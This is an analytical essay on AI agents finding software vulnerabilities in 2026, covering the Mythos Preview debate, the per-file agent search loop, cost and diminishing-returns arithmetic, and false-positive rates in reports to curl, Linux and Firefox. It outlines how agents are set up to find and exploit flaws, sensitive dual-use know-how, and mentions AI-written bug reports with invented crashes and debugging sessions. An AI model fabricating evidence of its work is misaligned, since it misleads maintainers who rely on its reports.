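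Gradualists expect agents, like fuzzing, to go from an alarming novelty to a routine part of software development. In 2024, Schneier described a future in which new code would be secure because developers would run the tools before release, while old code would stay vulnerable. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues also expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The two sides disagree about how long and how bad that transition will be, and the comparison with fuzzing is weaker on this question.

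A fuzzer finds a crash, but someone with rare skills still has to turn it into an exploit, so fuzzing left Ptacek's "scarcity of elite attention" more or less intact. An agent that does both jobs reduces that scarcity.

Fuzzing was also slow, and it depended on how people set it up. One study cited by Wang and colleagues found that fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzing had missed the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found, largely because OSS-Fuzz was testing a build without the relevant component. An agent can read the code, notice a checksum and calculate the right value, so the coverage wall is much less of an obstacle.

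Fuzzing turned out well for a particular kind of software. Google paid for OSS-Fuzz, and the projects it covered had developers who could respond to the bugs it found. Nobody runs an equivalent service for hospital printers. The history of fuzzing is good evidence about how well-maintained software fares in the long run, but it is little evidence about the neglected systems that worry Ptacek.

### Finding flaws was never the hard part

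David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was unimpressed by Mythos Preview. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he said in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said his industry finds them every day and has a backlog it does not fix. He added that the model does little about social engineering, in which an attacker gets in by pretending to be somebody's boss or an IT worker.

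This argument is compatible with the capability claim. Even if a model were a hundred times better at finding flaws than its predecessor, Lindner's pile would just grow faster.

But he is describing defenders, who have more flaws than they have time to fix. Attackers of hardened targets do not have to fix anything, and their main constraint has been finding and exploiting flaws.

Lindner supported his view with Anthropic's statement that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many software makers had probably not had time to fix the flaws or had not yet heard of them. Carlini and colleagues had been testing the model for about a month, and had people check the most serious findings before reporting them.

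*LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a blog post about the 500 flaws Opus 4.6 found, offers better support. It argues that a sudden flood of reports would create an enormous amount of work even if all of them were correct, because security patches are harder and more stressful than ordinary ones and many open-source maintainers are already close to burnout. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the updates, and few organisations could cope with hundreds a week. Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, which is already less time than many organisations need.

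Suppose the maintainers of the thumbnail program can fix ten vulnerabilities a month. If reports rise from 20 a month to 200, they can choose the worst ten to fix, but the other 190 stay open, and an attacker could find them with the same agent. Keith Levkoff, a reader of Schneier's 2024 post, argued from his work at a maker of home theatre equipment that if both sides get the same list of flaws at the same time, the attacker needs only one that still works, while the maker has to deal with all of them. On his reading, slow repair is a reason to expect more harm from better discovery.

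By the end of 2026, this argument looked weak for some software and strong for the rest. Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month show that a well-staffed project can greatly speed up repairs when it has to. A hospital cannot do the same for equipment that somebody must update by hand, and in such cases Lindner's point about fixing is also one of Ptacek's reasons for alarm.

### Familiar kinds of flaw

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations. Few programmers have received more AI-written security reports. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error. He had not yet seen them report a new kind of vulnerability.

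Stenberg also doubted the leap that Anthropic claimed. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The first Mythos Preview scan, which someone else ran for him, reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. He concluded that the hype was primarily marketing and saw no evidence that the model was significantly better than its rivals.

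That is a fair judgment about curl, but a step change would be hard to see there. As Stenberg says, the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and few projects have worked harder on security. His scepticism is also narrower than the headline suggests. He denies that Mythos Preview was a step change, but comes close to saying that AI tools as a whole were one. He considers AI analysers "significantly better" than any traditional ones and thinks that a project that has never used one will probably find a huge number of flaws when it does.

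Mozilla's experience was similar on technique but completely different on how capable the model was. *The zero-days are numbered* says that Mozilla's developers had seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher could not have found, and had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. Both observations fit the claim that models only recombine what people know. Together they also make that claim much less reassuring, because an attacker who can buy the work of an elite researcher for the price of some computing time has little need for a new technique.

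Schneier and Lie (2026) point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, the major browsers and the Linux kernel. They expect Mythos Preview to be least able to find or exploit bugs in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. If they are right, obscurity still gives Ptacek's neglected targets some protection, because an attacker would need to supply expertise in the field.

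A reader of Schneier and Lie's essay asked whether anyone needs a model this capable to attack such software, which is usually insecure. That seems a good objection, since a weak model may be enough for a target that nobody has hardened, and an attacker who can obtain the code or the manual can give it to the agent. Schneier and Lie's argument is about how well the model works without help, and they acknowledge that an attacker with the right expertise could get a great deal out of it.

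Stenberg's and Mozilla's observations describe the spring of 2026. Several stronger models have appeared since, so those observations are a poor basis for predicting that models will never invent anything.

### The people making the claims

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that the alarm was based on a test with the sandbox turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

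His point about the sandbox is correct for the 181 Firefox exploits, but Carlini and colleagues also reported a separate browser exploit that linked four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. They described it only in outline, which illustrates the critics' complaint that the more impressive results were harder for outsiders to check.

Schneier and Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, but it had not said how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. Without that number, they argued, nobody could tell whether the showcased successes were typical. They added that this was not an indictment of Anthropic. In an interview posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, Schneier was blunter about the "amazing step change", saying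 the evidence so far was "that it might not be".

Others questioned the company's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone. *That Mythos Moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that some critics recalled 2019, when OpenAI presented its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in full.

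Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called the "Mythos drama" "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. He had earlier accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into stricter rules, during a dispute over a cyberattack that Anthropic said an AI had carried out with little human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he expected these rules to disadvantage open models. His two accusations don't fit together very well, since people who are deluding themselves believe what they say. He was also not neutral in the earlier dispute, because he still worked for Meta, which had released open models.

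Much of the case that Mythos Preview was nothing special went back to one piece of work by AISLE, a company that sells a competing way of finding vulnerabilities. LeCun was replying to a post in which AISLE said that small, cheap models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis, and Schneier and Lie cite AISLE for the same point. Newport cites an experiment by Stanislav Fort and a separate statement by the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face. Fort had done the experiment at AISLE, and a reader of Newport's blog pointed out that the chief executive was describing that same experiment.

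A financial interest doesn't settle whether a claim is true, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence, and some has since arrived. AISI, Mozilla and Cloudflare all used the model and found a real advance, although Mozilla and Cloudflare got their access from Anthropic. Anthropic later published the share of checked reports that reviewers found valid. It had also promised to replace each cryptographic fingerprint with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, though flaws it has not yet reported have no fixed deadline. It was reasonable in April 2026 to suspect that Anthropic had little to support its claims, but that suspicion is hard to maintain now.

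The complaint about exaggeration has held up better. In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line, writing that Anthropic had not shown that the model could fully break into up-to-date Windows, Mac or Linux machines, and that only the best state-backed groups had ever broken into iPhones remotely. He still thought AI had become a huge problem for security, and put the odds that people had overstated this particular model's abilities at 50/50.

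Marcus also remained concerned despite the doubts. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", and another who could not tell justified panic from advertising. But he credited Anthropic with restraint and wrote that Mythos "may wreak havoc" even if it was unreliable outside coding and mathematics. He wanted governments to decide what companies may release, so that the public would not have to guess which warnings were sincere.

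## How agents search source code, and whether returns diminish

As Ptacek says, agents will keep searching for as long as somebody pays for it, but the value of more searching depends on what it finds. If the thousandth run over the same code still turns up serious flaws, anyone with enough money can keep finding vulnerabilities. If it mostly repeats earlier findings, agents will cause one large wave of discoveries, followed by far fewer.

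### One run per file

Carlini's method with Opus 4.6 was a simple loop that, according to Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, anyone could write in 15 minutes. It goes through a project's source files and starts a separate run of Claude for each one, asking it to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. Each run writes a report. A second round of runs then checks the reports one at a time to see whether the flaws are exploitable. Ptacek says nearly all of them were.

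For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues kept this design but added a first step, in which the model scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The picture-reading code in the thumbnail program would probably get a 5 too. The runs start with the highest-scoring files and work down.

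Each run takes place in a sealed-off copy of the project with no internet connection. The agent reads code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it can write a report with a working demonstration, or concludes that there is no bug. The final review also covers whether the bug is interesting, to exclude real flaws that would affect only one user in a million.

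Giving each run a different starting file divides up the work and also raises the chance of finding flaws in files the model would seldom open on its own. Suppose a project has 100 files and a single flaw, which is in one of those seldom-opened files. Without an assigned starting file, each run might have a one in 10,000 chance of finding the flaw, so 100 runs would have about a 1 percent chance in total. If each run starts in a different file, one run starts in the file with the flaw and might have a one in ten chance of finding it, which raises the total for the 100 runs to about 10 percent.

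Randomness alone does not spread the runs across the code, because a model's random choices still favour the same obvious places. Ptacek compares the runs to pulls on a slot machine and says that giving each one a starting file keeps them from all settling on the same boring answer. Carlini and colleagues say they did it because they did not want to find the same bug hundreds of times.

The scoring step can cause agents to miss vulnerabilities, though. Ptacek points out that vulnerabilities tend not to be in the obvious security code, such as the part that stores passwords, and that researchers find them by following untrusted input through the rest of the program. If the model scores a file too low, the budget may run out before an agent starts there. The scoring also puts the most promising runs first, so the first hundred are likely to produce better results than the next thousand.

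### What a finding costs

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but that figure is misleading because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Attributing the full $20,000 cost of all the runs to that one flaw would be just as misleading, since the same money also paid for the other findings. If "several dozen" findings means between 36 and 60, the average cost was at most about $330 to $560 per finding.

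The average leaves out the time people spend checking the findings, and most of the findings were less serious than the crash. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. The one Anthropic described in detail was 16 years old, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

Some searches are much cheaper. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each before anyone checks them. The price per finding means little unless we know how many findings are real and how serious they are.

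### The arithmetic of repeated search

Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a single run finds bug *i*. The run misses the bug with probability 1 − *pᵢ*, so *k* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. Adding up each bug's chance of turning up at least once gives the number of different bugs that the search finds on average:

expected number of distinct bugs after *k* runs = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

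The table uses an invented program with 100 bugs. Ten are easy, and each run has a 1 in 50 chance of finding any one of them. The chance is 1 in 1,000 for each of the thirty hard bugs and 1 in 50,000 for each of the sixty very hard ones. The last column shows the average cost of each additional bug found compared with the row above, assuming $20 a run, which is roughly the upper limit for OpenBSD.

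| Runs | Easy bugs found (of 10) | Hard (of 30) | Very hard (of 60) | Total | Cost per additional bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 12 | $170 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 1.2 | 30 | $970 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30 | 11 | 51 | $8,700 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 52 | 92 | $44,000 |

With a fixed set of bugs and an unchanging model, returns always diminish. Each run finds fewer new bugs, on average, than the run before it, though how fast the number falls can vary. In the search shown in the table, finding the next bug came to take more than 250 times as many runs as it did at the start. But the search kept finding new bugs, and every tenfold increase in runs added at least as many as the previous one did (about 19, then 21, then 41).

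Fuzzing has diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional bug. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines.

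This is good news for defenders who search first. In the invented program, an attacker who starts before anyone else needs about five runs, or $100, to find a bug. If the developers first pay for 10,000 runs and fix all 51 bugs they find, about 49 very hard ones remain, and an attacker needs about a thousand runs, or $20,000, to find one. Fixing about half the bugs makes the attacker's first one 200 times as expensive. In software that nobody has searched, the first bug still costs about $100, which is one more reason to worry about Ptacek's neglected targets.

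The formula assumes that runs are independent and that each bug's chance of being found stays the same, but one discovery can lead to another. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes an "army" of researchers who feed every newly announced curl fix to their models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere or gaps in the fix. Each disclosure makes related bugs easier to find, so returns may fall more slowly than the table suggests.

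### When the old chance was zero

Suppose a new model is ten times as likely as the old one to find each hard or very hard bug in a single run. A thousand runs of the new model would find about 51 bugs, the same as ten thousand runs of the old one. The chance that *k* runs all miss a bug, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is close to e^(−*pk*) when *p* is small, so multiplying *p* by ten has about the same effect as multiplying *k* by ten. The new model is therefore equivalent to a tenfold cut in the price of a run, and switching to it gains nothing if each run also costs ten times as much.

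The equivalence fails if the old model had no chance of finding some of the bugs. Suppose it could never find the 60 very hard ones, perhaps because finding them requires keeping track of more details than it can manage. It would stop at 40 bugs, however much its owner spent. A new model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding each very hard bug per run would find about 11 of them in a thousand runs.

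Much of the argument about discovery depends on this exception. If earlier models had a small chance of finding the flaws that Mythos Preview found, the burst of discoveries in 2026 could have come largely from spending, and someone could have made them earlier by spending more. If their chance was zero, the new model found flaws that earlier models could not have found on any budget.

It is hard to tell whether a model has no chance of finding a bug or a very small one. If it fails to find a known bug in *n* runs, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its chance per run at about 3/*n*. A thousand failures would rule out only chances above roughly 1 in 330, and would cost up to $20,000 at the OpenBSD price. Public benchmarks do not help much, because in June Epoch AI knew of none for finding vulnerabilities in source code that could still separate the best models. AISLE's results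 suggest that small models had some chance of finding the bug when a run looked at the right code, but they do not show how many runs a small model would need to reach that code.

In an internal test, Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, which allows a rough comparison at a fixed number of runs. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, while the newer Mythos Preview produced 595. Its average chance of causing an ordinary crash per attempt was slightly more than double that of the older models, which looks like a reduction in the number of attempts needed per crash. The gap was much wider at the highest severity level, where Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and the older models took control of none, but that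 has more to do with exploiting bugs than with finding them.

Small improvements can also multiply when a flaw has several parts. The OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check that was normally harmless with a mistake in code that seemed unreachable. If finding such a flaw takes two separate insights, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of each, it will have both in one run out of 10,000. A model ten times better at each will have both in one run out of 100, so it is 100 times more likely to find the flaw. With three insights, it would be 1,000 times more likely. Steady progress on the separate steps could therefore look like a step change for the most intricate flaws, even if the chance of finding simple ones hardly changes.

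Fuzzers had almost no chance of finding some flaws. The FFmpeg flaw appears only when a single video frame contains tens of thousands of separate pieces (ordinary video uses a handful). Random changes to a normal file are very unlikely to produce such a frame, but an agent that has read the code can build one on purpose. Carlini and colleagues call this a qualitative difference, and it seems to be one when agents are compared with fuzzers. It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview differed from earlier models in the same way.

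### Firefox and curl

Security-conscious people have tested both Firefox and curl for years, but Mythos Preview produced very different results on the two. Stenberg's slides list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, while in curl Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Wiblin's figure of 423 for Firefox counts security fixes in April alone, so it need not match Stenberg's.

The size of the two programs explains part of the difference. curl has about 185,000 lines of C code, and a browser is many times larger, so it has far more places where a flaw could be. Another reason is that other AI tools had already found curl's easy bugs, as Stenberg noted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

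Epoch AI went further in June, saying that earlier AIs seemed to have found all the curl vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview could otherwise have found. That was a reasonable reading of one scan, but later discoveries make it look doubtful. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan found 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. No earlier curl release had fixed so many. By November, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

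Luna Tong of Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl using OSS Scanner, the company's new service that searches important open-source projects. In the worst case, it let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to that server. Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst in a long time, although he thought an attack would most likely just crash the program.

So curl was not close to running out of undiscovered vulnerabilities in May. A single scan is a small sample, so finding little does not show that little is left. We can't tell from the later discoveries whether the first scan was too short or the model too weak, because the later searchers used other tools and probably newer models.

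The typical finding does seem to be getting less serious. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November and had rated 44 of them low severity. Stenberg's team accepted five, all as low severity. Another 36 were real bugs with no effect on security, and the remaining four were either not bugs or simply wrong. The share of real bugs with no effect on security was 80 percent, up from an average of about 43 percent earlier in the year. Part of the increase is due to curl adopting stricter criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

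Stenberg also noticed that many recent reports depend on strange combinations of curl's options that real applications are unlikely to use. He thinks there are almost infinitely many such combinations. If he is right, agents may never run out of things to report in curl, even after they have found nearly everything an attacker would want. The number of reports would then not show the diminishing returns. Tong's discovery is a reason not to rely too much on this argument, since one serious flaw can turn up among dozens of trivial ones.

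### Is the stock of bugs shrinking?

Duplicate reports are one clue to whether returns diminish. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes him on the "enormous duplication" that results when different people find the same bugs. Tarreau had noticed the first signs of this duplication in the spring.

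Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If a second catch contains half the fish they tagged in the first, it probably contains about half of all the fish. Suppose two teams each make a thousand runs on the invented program. Each finds about 30 bugs, and 22 of those are the same. The biologists' method then gives a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 22, or about 41 bugs, when there are 100. The estimate misses nearly all of the very hard bugs because neither team has found them. The duplicates on the Linux list are decent evidence that few bugs remain within easy reach of current tools, but they provide very little information about harder bugs. A better model could bring those within reach and start another flood of reports.

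On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that, according to the lead developer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in a sandbox, fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. He wrote that "we _may_ be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but advised people not to hold their breath. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), reported this as a sign that the worst might be over.

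That goes a little further than the evidence. Fixes can outpace reports because fewer reports arrive or because developers fix bugs faster, and Torvalds did not say which had happened. If 100 reports arrive each week and developers deal with 110, the backlog shrinks even though people are finding as many bugs as before.

Three weeks later there was still no clear drop. Release candidates, the test versions of a new kernel, normally get smaller as the final release approaches. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026) reports that the fifth one, on 29 November, was still noticeably larger than usual. Many of its fixes were to code that handles rare errors, which seldom runs but which language models are good at checking. This fits the pattern at curl, where the bugs were numerous but less serious.

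The size of a kernel release is a crude measure of AI's effect. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only reason for the record size of version 7.4. People expected it to be a long-term release, which developers maintain for years, so contributors had a reason to get their code in.

Other projects had not seen a peak by the autumn. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and a record 974 in September, according to Slashdot. Stenberg wrote in October that he saw no end to curl's flood and did not expect it to ease within several months, though in slides from the same month he predicted that it would "probably" slow down eventually.

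### New code brings new bugs

Unlike the invented program, real programs keep changing. Stenberg counted over 300 changes to curl in a little more than three weeks, about 200 of them bug fixes. Linux changes much faster. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a record 19,671 changes since the previous version, in a code base that had grown to 41.6 million lines. Some of those changes, including some that fixed vulnerabilities, will have introduced new ones.

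Suppose programmers add five vulnerabilities a month to a program, and searchers find and fix a tenth of those present each month. The number of vulnerabilities settles at 50, where the searchers remove as many as the programmers add. Then a better tool lets the searchers find and fix a fifth each month. Discoveries jump from five to ten in the first month, then fall as fewer vulnerabilities remain. After a year, they are back to just over five a month, with about 27 vulnerabilities left in the program.

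A tool that permanently improves the search should therefore produce a surge of reports that later subsides. In the long run, the number of discoveries depends on how many flaws programmers add, and the lasting effect of the better tool is that fewer remain. A fall in reports to Linux in 2027 would not show that the step change was hype. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*, Torvalds similarly calls AI-found bugs "short-term pain" because the software is better once somebody has fixed them.

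The age of newly found flaws would be a better test than their number. While searchers work through a backlog, many of the flaws they find will be old, like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and the 25-year-old one in curl. Once they clear it, most of the flaws they find should be in recent code.

AI could raise or lower the rate of new flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect developers to use models to catch bugs before releasing new code, which would lower the rate. But models also help people write more code, which somebody has to review. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, cut back his reviewing because of the volume of AI-generated changes. He told The Register that these had gone from appearing once a week to making up half of what he reviews. If other reviewers do the same and nothing replaces their work, more flaws will get through.

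The number of vulnerabilities falls only when someone fixes the ones already found. If a printer's manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the printer's flaws remain, and each better AI model makes them easier to find.

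## Verifying findings and the cost of false positives

A search that costs $20 a run can still be expensive if most of its findings are wrong, because somebody has to read them. Ptacek assumed that a simple test shows whether an attempt has worked, but only some kinds of flaw have such a test. For others, a person first has to decide what the program should have done.

### Flaws that check themselves

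If the thumbnail program writes past the end of its memory, that is a bug whatever the photo company intended, because no program should do it. A sanitizer tracks which memory the program may use, checks each access and reports the first invalid one. An agent that suspects the size calculation is wrong only has to make a picture with dimensions that should trigger the error and run the program on it.

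Carlini and colleagues write that Address Sanitizer, which detects memory errors, can "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They looked mainly at memory errors partly because these are easy to check, so their success rate is poor evidence about other kinds of flaw.

A sanitizer alarm proves that an invalid memory access occurred, but not that an attacker can reach the flaw. A run without an alarm is even weaker evidence that the code is safe, since the agent may have created the wrong test input. A project that accepts only demonstrated crashes will therefore reject some real vulnerabilities along with the false positives.

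Anyone who relies on the test also has to run it. In his October slides, Stenberg debunks an AI-written report to curl that included a debugging session from a supposed crash. The crash, the function said to have caused it, and the debugging session were all made up.

### Flaws that need a rule

Suppose Anna, a customer of the photo company, changes a number in the website's address and sees a picture belonging to Ben. Nothing crashes, and the server runs its code as written. This is a vulnerability if Ben's picture was private, but normal behaviour if he had shared it. No general-purpose tool can distinguish the two cases until somebody has written down the company's rules on sharing.

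*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra et al., 2026) describes agents that apply such rules to web applications. To test whether one user can read another's data, the agent logs in as both. It counts a finding only if the reply to the attacker contains the victim's data and is more than the site's standard empty page, and a baseline reply does not contain that data. For a flaw in business logic, such as a bank accepting transfers of negative amounts, the agent compares the accounts before and after the transfer.

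In one version, ordinary code makes the final decision instead of the language model. This version confirmed 68 of the 118 known flaws in five test applications. Dahiya and colleagues write that this code cannot produce false positives "by construction", but elsewhere they put the system's false positive rate at under 20 percent. The second claim is easier to believe, because code can apply a rule perfectly when the rule itself is wrong. For example, if Ben had shared his picture, Anna's visit could still meet all three conditions even though it was allowed.

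Many flaws need this second kind of check, even in software that is prone to memory errors. curl is written in C, which does little to prevent such errors. Yet in his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed between January and November 2026 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Most of the other 67 would probably not have set off a memory sanitizer. Mythos Preview also mistook intended behaviour for flaws in its first scan of curl, where three of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were behaviours that curl's documentation already describes.

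### When most candidates are wrong

Let π be the share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities, *t* the share of the real ones that a checker accepts, and *f* the share of the false ones that it accepts by mistake. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are real:

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 2 percent of 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities are real, a checker that accepts 90 percent of the real ones passes on 18 of the 20. If it also accepts 10 percent of the 980 false candidates, it passes on 98 of those, and a maintainer has to read 116 reports to find the 18 real vulnerabilities, a precision of about 16 percent. If it accepts only 0.1 percent of the false candidates, it passes on about one, and the maintainer has to read only 19 reports to find the same 18, a precision of about 95 percent.

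Precision rises quickly as *f* falls, reaching about 65 percent when *f* is 1 percent. So a steady improvement in checking can look like a sudden change to maintainers, because the reports they receive go from mostly false to mostly valid within a few model releases. Better searching has a similar effect. If 20 percent of the candidates were real, even the worse of the two checkers would reach 69 percent precision.

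Checking everything twice helps if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose two independent checks each accept 90 percent of real candidates and 10 percent of false ones. Together they would accept 81 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones. If about 2 percent of candidates are real, that gives a precision of about 62 percent. Carlini and colleagues have a second copy of the same model review each report. The copy may well make the same mistake as the original, in which case the second check adds little. A sanitizer is more useful as a second check because its errors are unrelated to the model's.

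Checking findings can cost far more than searching for them. According to Stenberg's slides, reviewing the 3,560 findings from Contrast Security's $315 scan, at half an hour each, cost $128,000. That is about 400 times the cost of the scan, and it excludes the cost of fixing anything. The review cost per real finding would be about $1,800 if 2 percent of the findings were real, or about $72 if half were.

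### Rates that do not compare

Heelan's search of the Linux kernel with o3 in May 2025 produced roughly one real finding for every 50 false ones. Irregular points out that he used only the model, with no agent and no tools. The model could read code and flag possible vulnerabilities, but it could not run tests to check them.

Less than a year later, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them proved to be real. The model was better, but a sanitizer had also filtered out failed candidates before the count. "Real" may mean only that the bugs existed, whether or not they threatened security. Mozilla's work with the same model uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, so if both numbers describe the same batch, about a fifth of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

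The 89 percent figure for Mythos Preview is the share of 198 reports in which human reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. Carlini and colleagues add that the ratings were within one level of each other in 98 percent of the reports. Neither figure measures how many of the model's original suspicions were wrong, an omission Schneier and Lie complained about.

In a separate and harder test than the web applications, Dahiya and colleagues had six general-purpose models and one of their own classify individual functions as vulnerable or harmless. Of the 150 samples, 78 were vulnerable. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 percent of the harmless functions, which the paper's abstract rounds to 10 to 50 percent. That percentage is *f* in the formula. It differs from the share of reports that are false, which also depends on how many functions are vulnerable.

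The last column of the table applies the formula to five of the models, assuming that only 2 percent of functions are vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught | Harmless functions flagged | Precision in the test (52% vulnerable) | Precision if 2% were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 10% | 90% | 15% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 85% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 78% | 6% |
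| Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 73% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 70% | 4% |

Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security work needs specialised models like their own, which is at the top of the table and had the fewest false alarms. But if vulnerable functions are rare, only about one in seven of its alarms would be real, which would still leave maintainers with too many false ones. The more useful lesson is probably that models should not judge code by reading one function at a time. An agent can look up where the function gets its data and then test its guess.

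When Gemini 3.1 Pro tested the web applications using the researchers' procedures, it reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones, a precision of 52 percent. It missed the other 70 real flaws.

These tests differed too much to show whether models became less reliable during 2026. Opus 4.6, which scored 100 percent, could run the program and check its work with a sanitizer, while the newer Opus 4.7, which wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless functions, had only a piece of code and a question. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which several generations of models search the same software with the same tools and report every suspicion before any filtering.

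### From invented reports to accurate ones

Stenberg's record of the reports curl receives is less controlled than a benchmark, but it follows one project over several years, and the same people judge the reports.

In 2024, curl's maintainer did not mind rubbish bug reports very much. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) explains that the worse a report is, the faster the team can dismiss it, usually within a few minutes. Long, well-presented reports that turn out to be wrong take much more time.

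Language models made it easy to write that second kind. In the 20 December 2025 issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg counted twelve submissions in a week through HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's bounty programme. None was a vulnerability, though some good reports arrived by email. In the 27 December issue, he counted nine more, one of them real. Some of the others took considerable time to disprove, and one report was 736 lines long.

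Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried several ways to stop bad AI-generated reports, according to LWN's account of a talk he gave. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people who used it, but anyone can open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

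Some AI-generated findings were useful even then. In the issue of 17 October 2025, Stenberg reports that his team had finished reviewing 809 possible problems from AISLE and another company, ZeroPath. About 15 percent, roughly 120, were real, and the team fixed them. Experienced people had run the companies' tools and sent the results as a list, whereas many bounty hunters seem to have passed on whatever a chatbot told them.

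The invented reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April they were no longer a problem, and 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI or slightly higher. Of the remaining reports, a much larger share than before described real bugs. In August he received one report from someone who had been "grossly misled" by his AI, and he wrote about it with surprise in that week's email.

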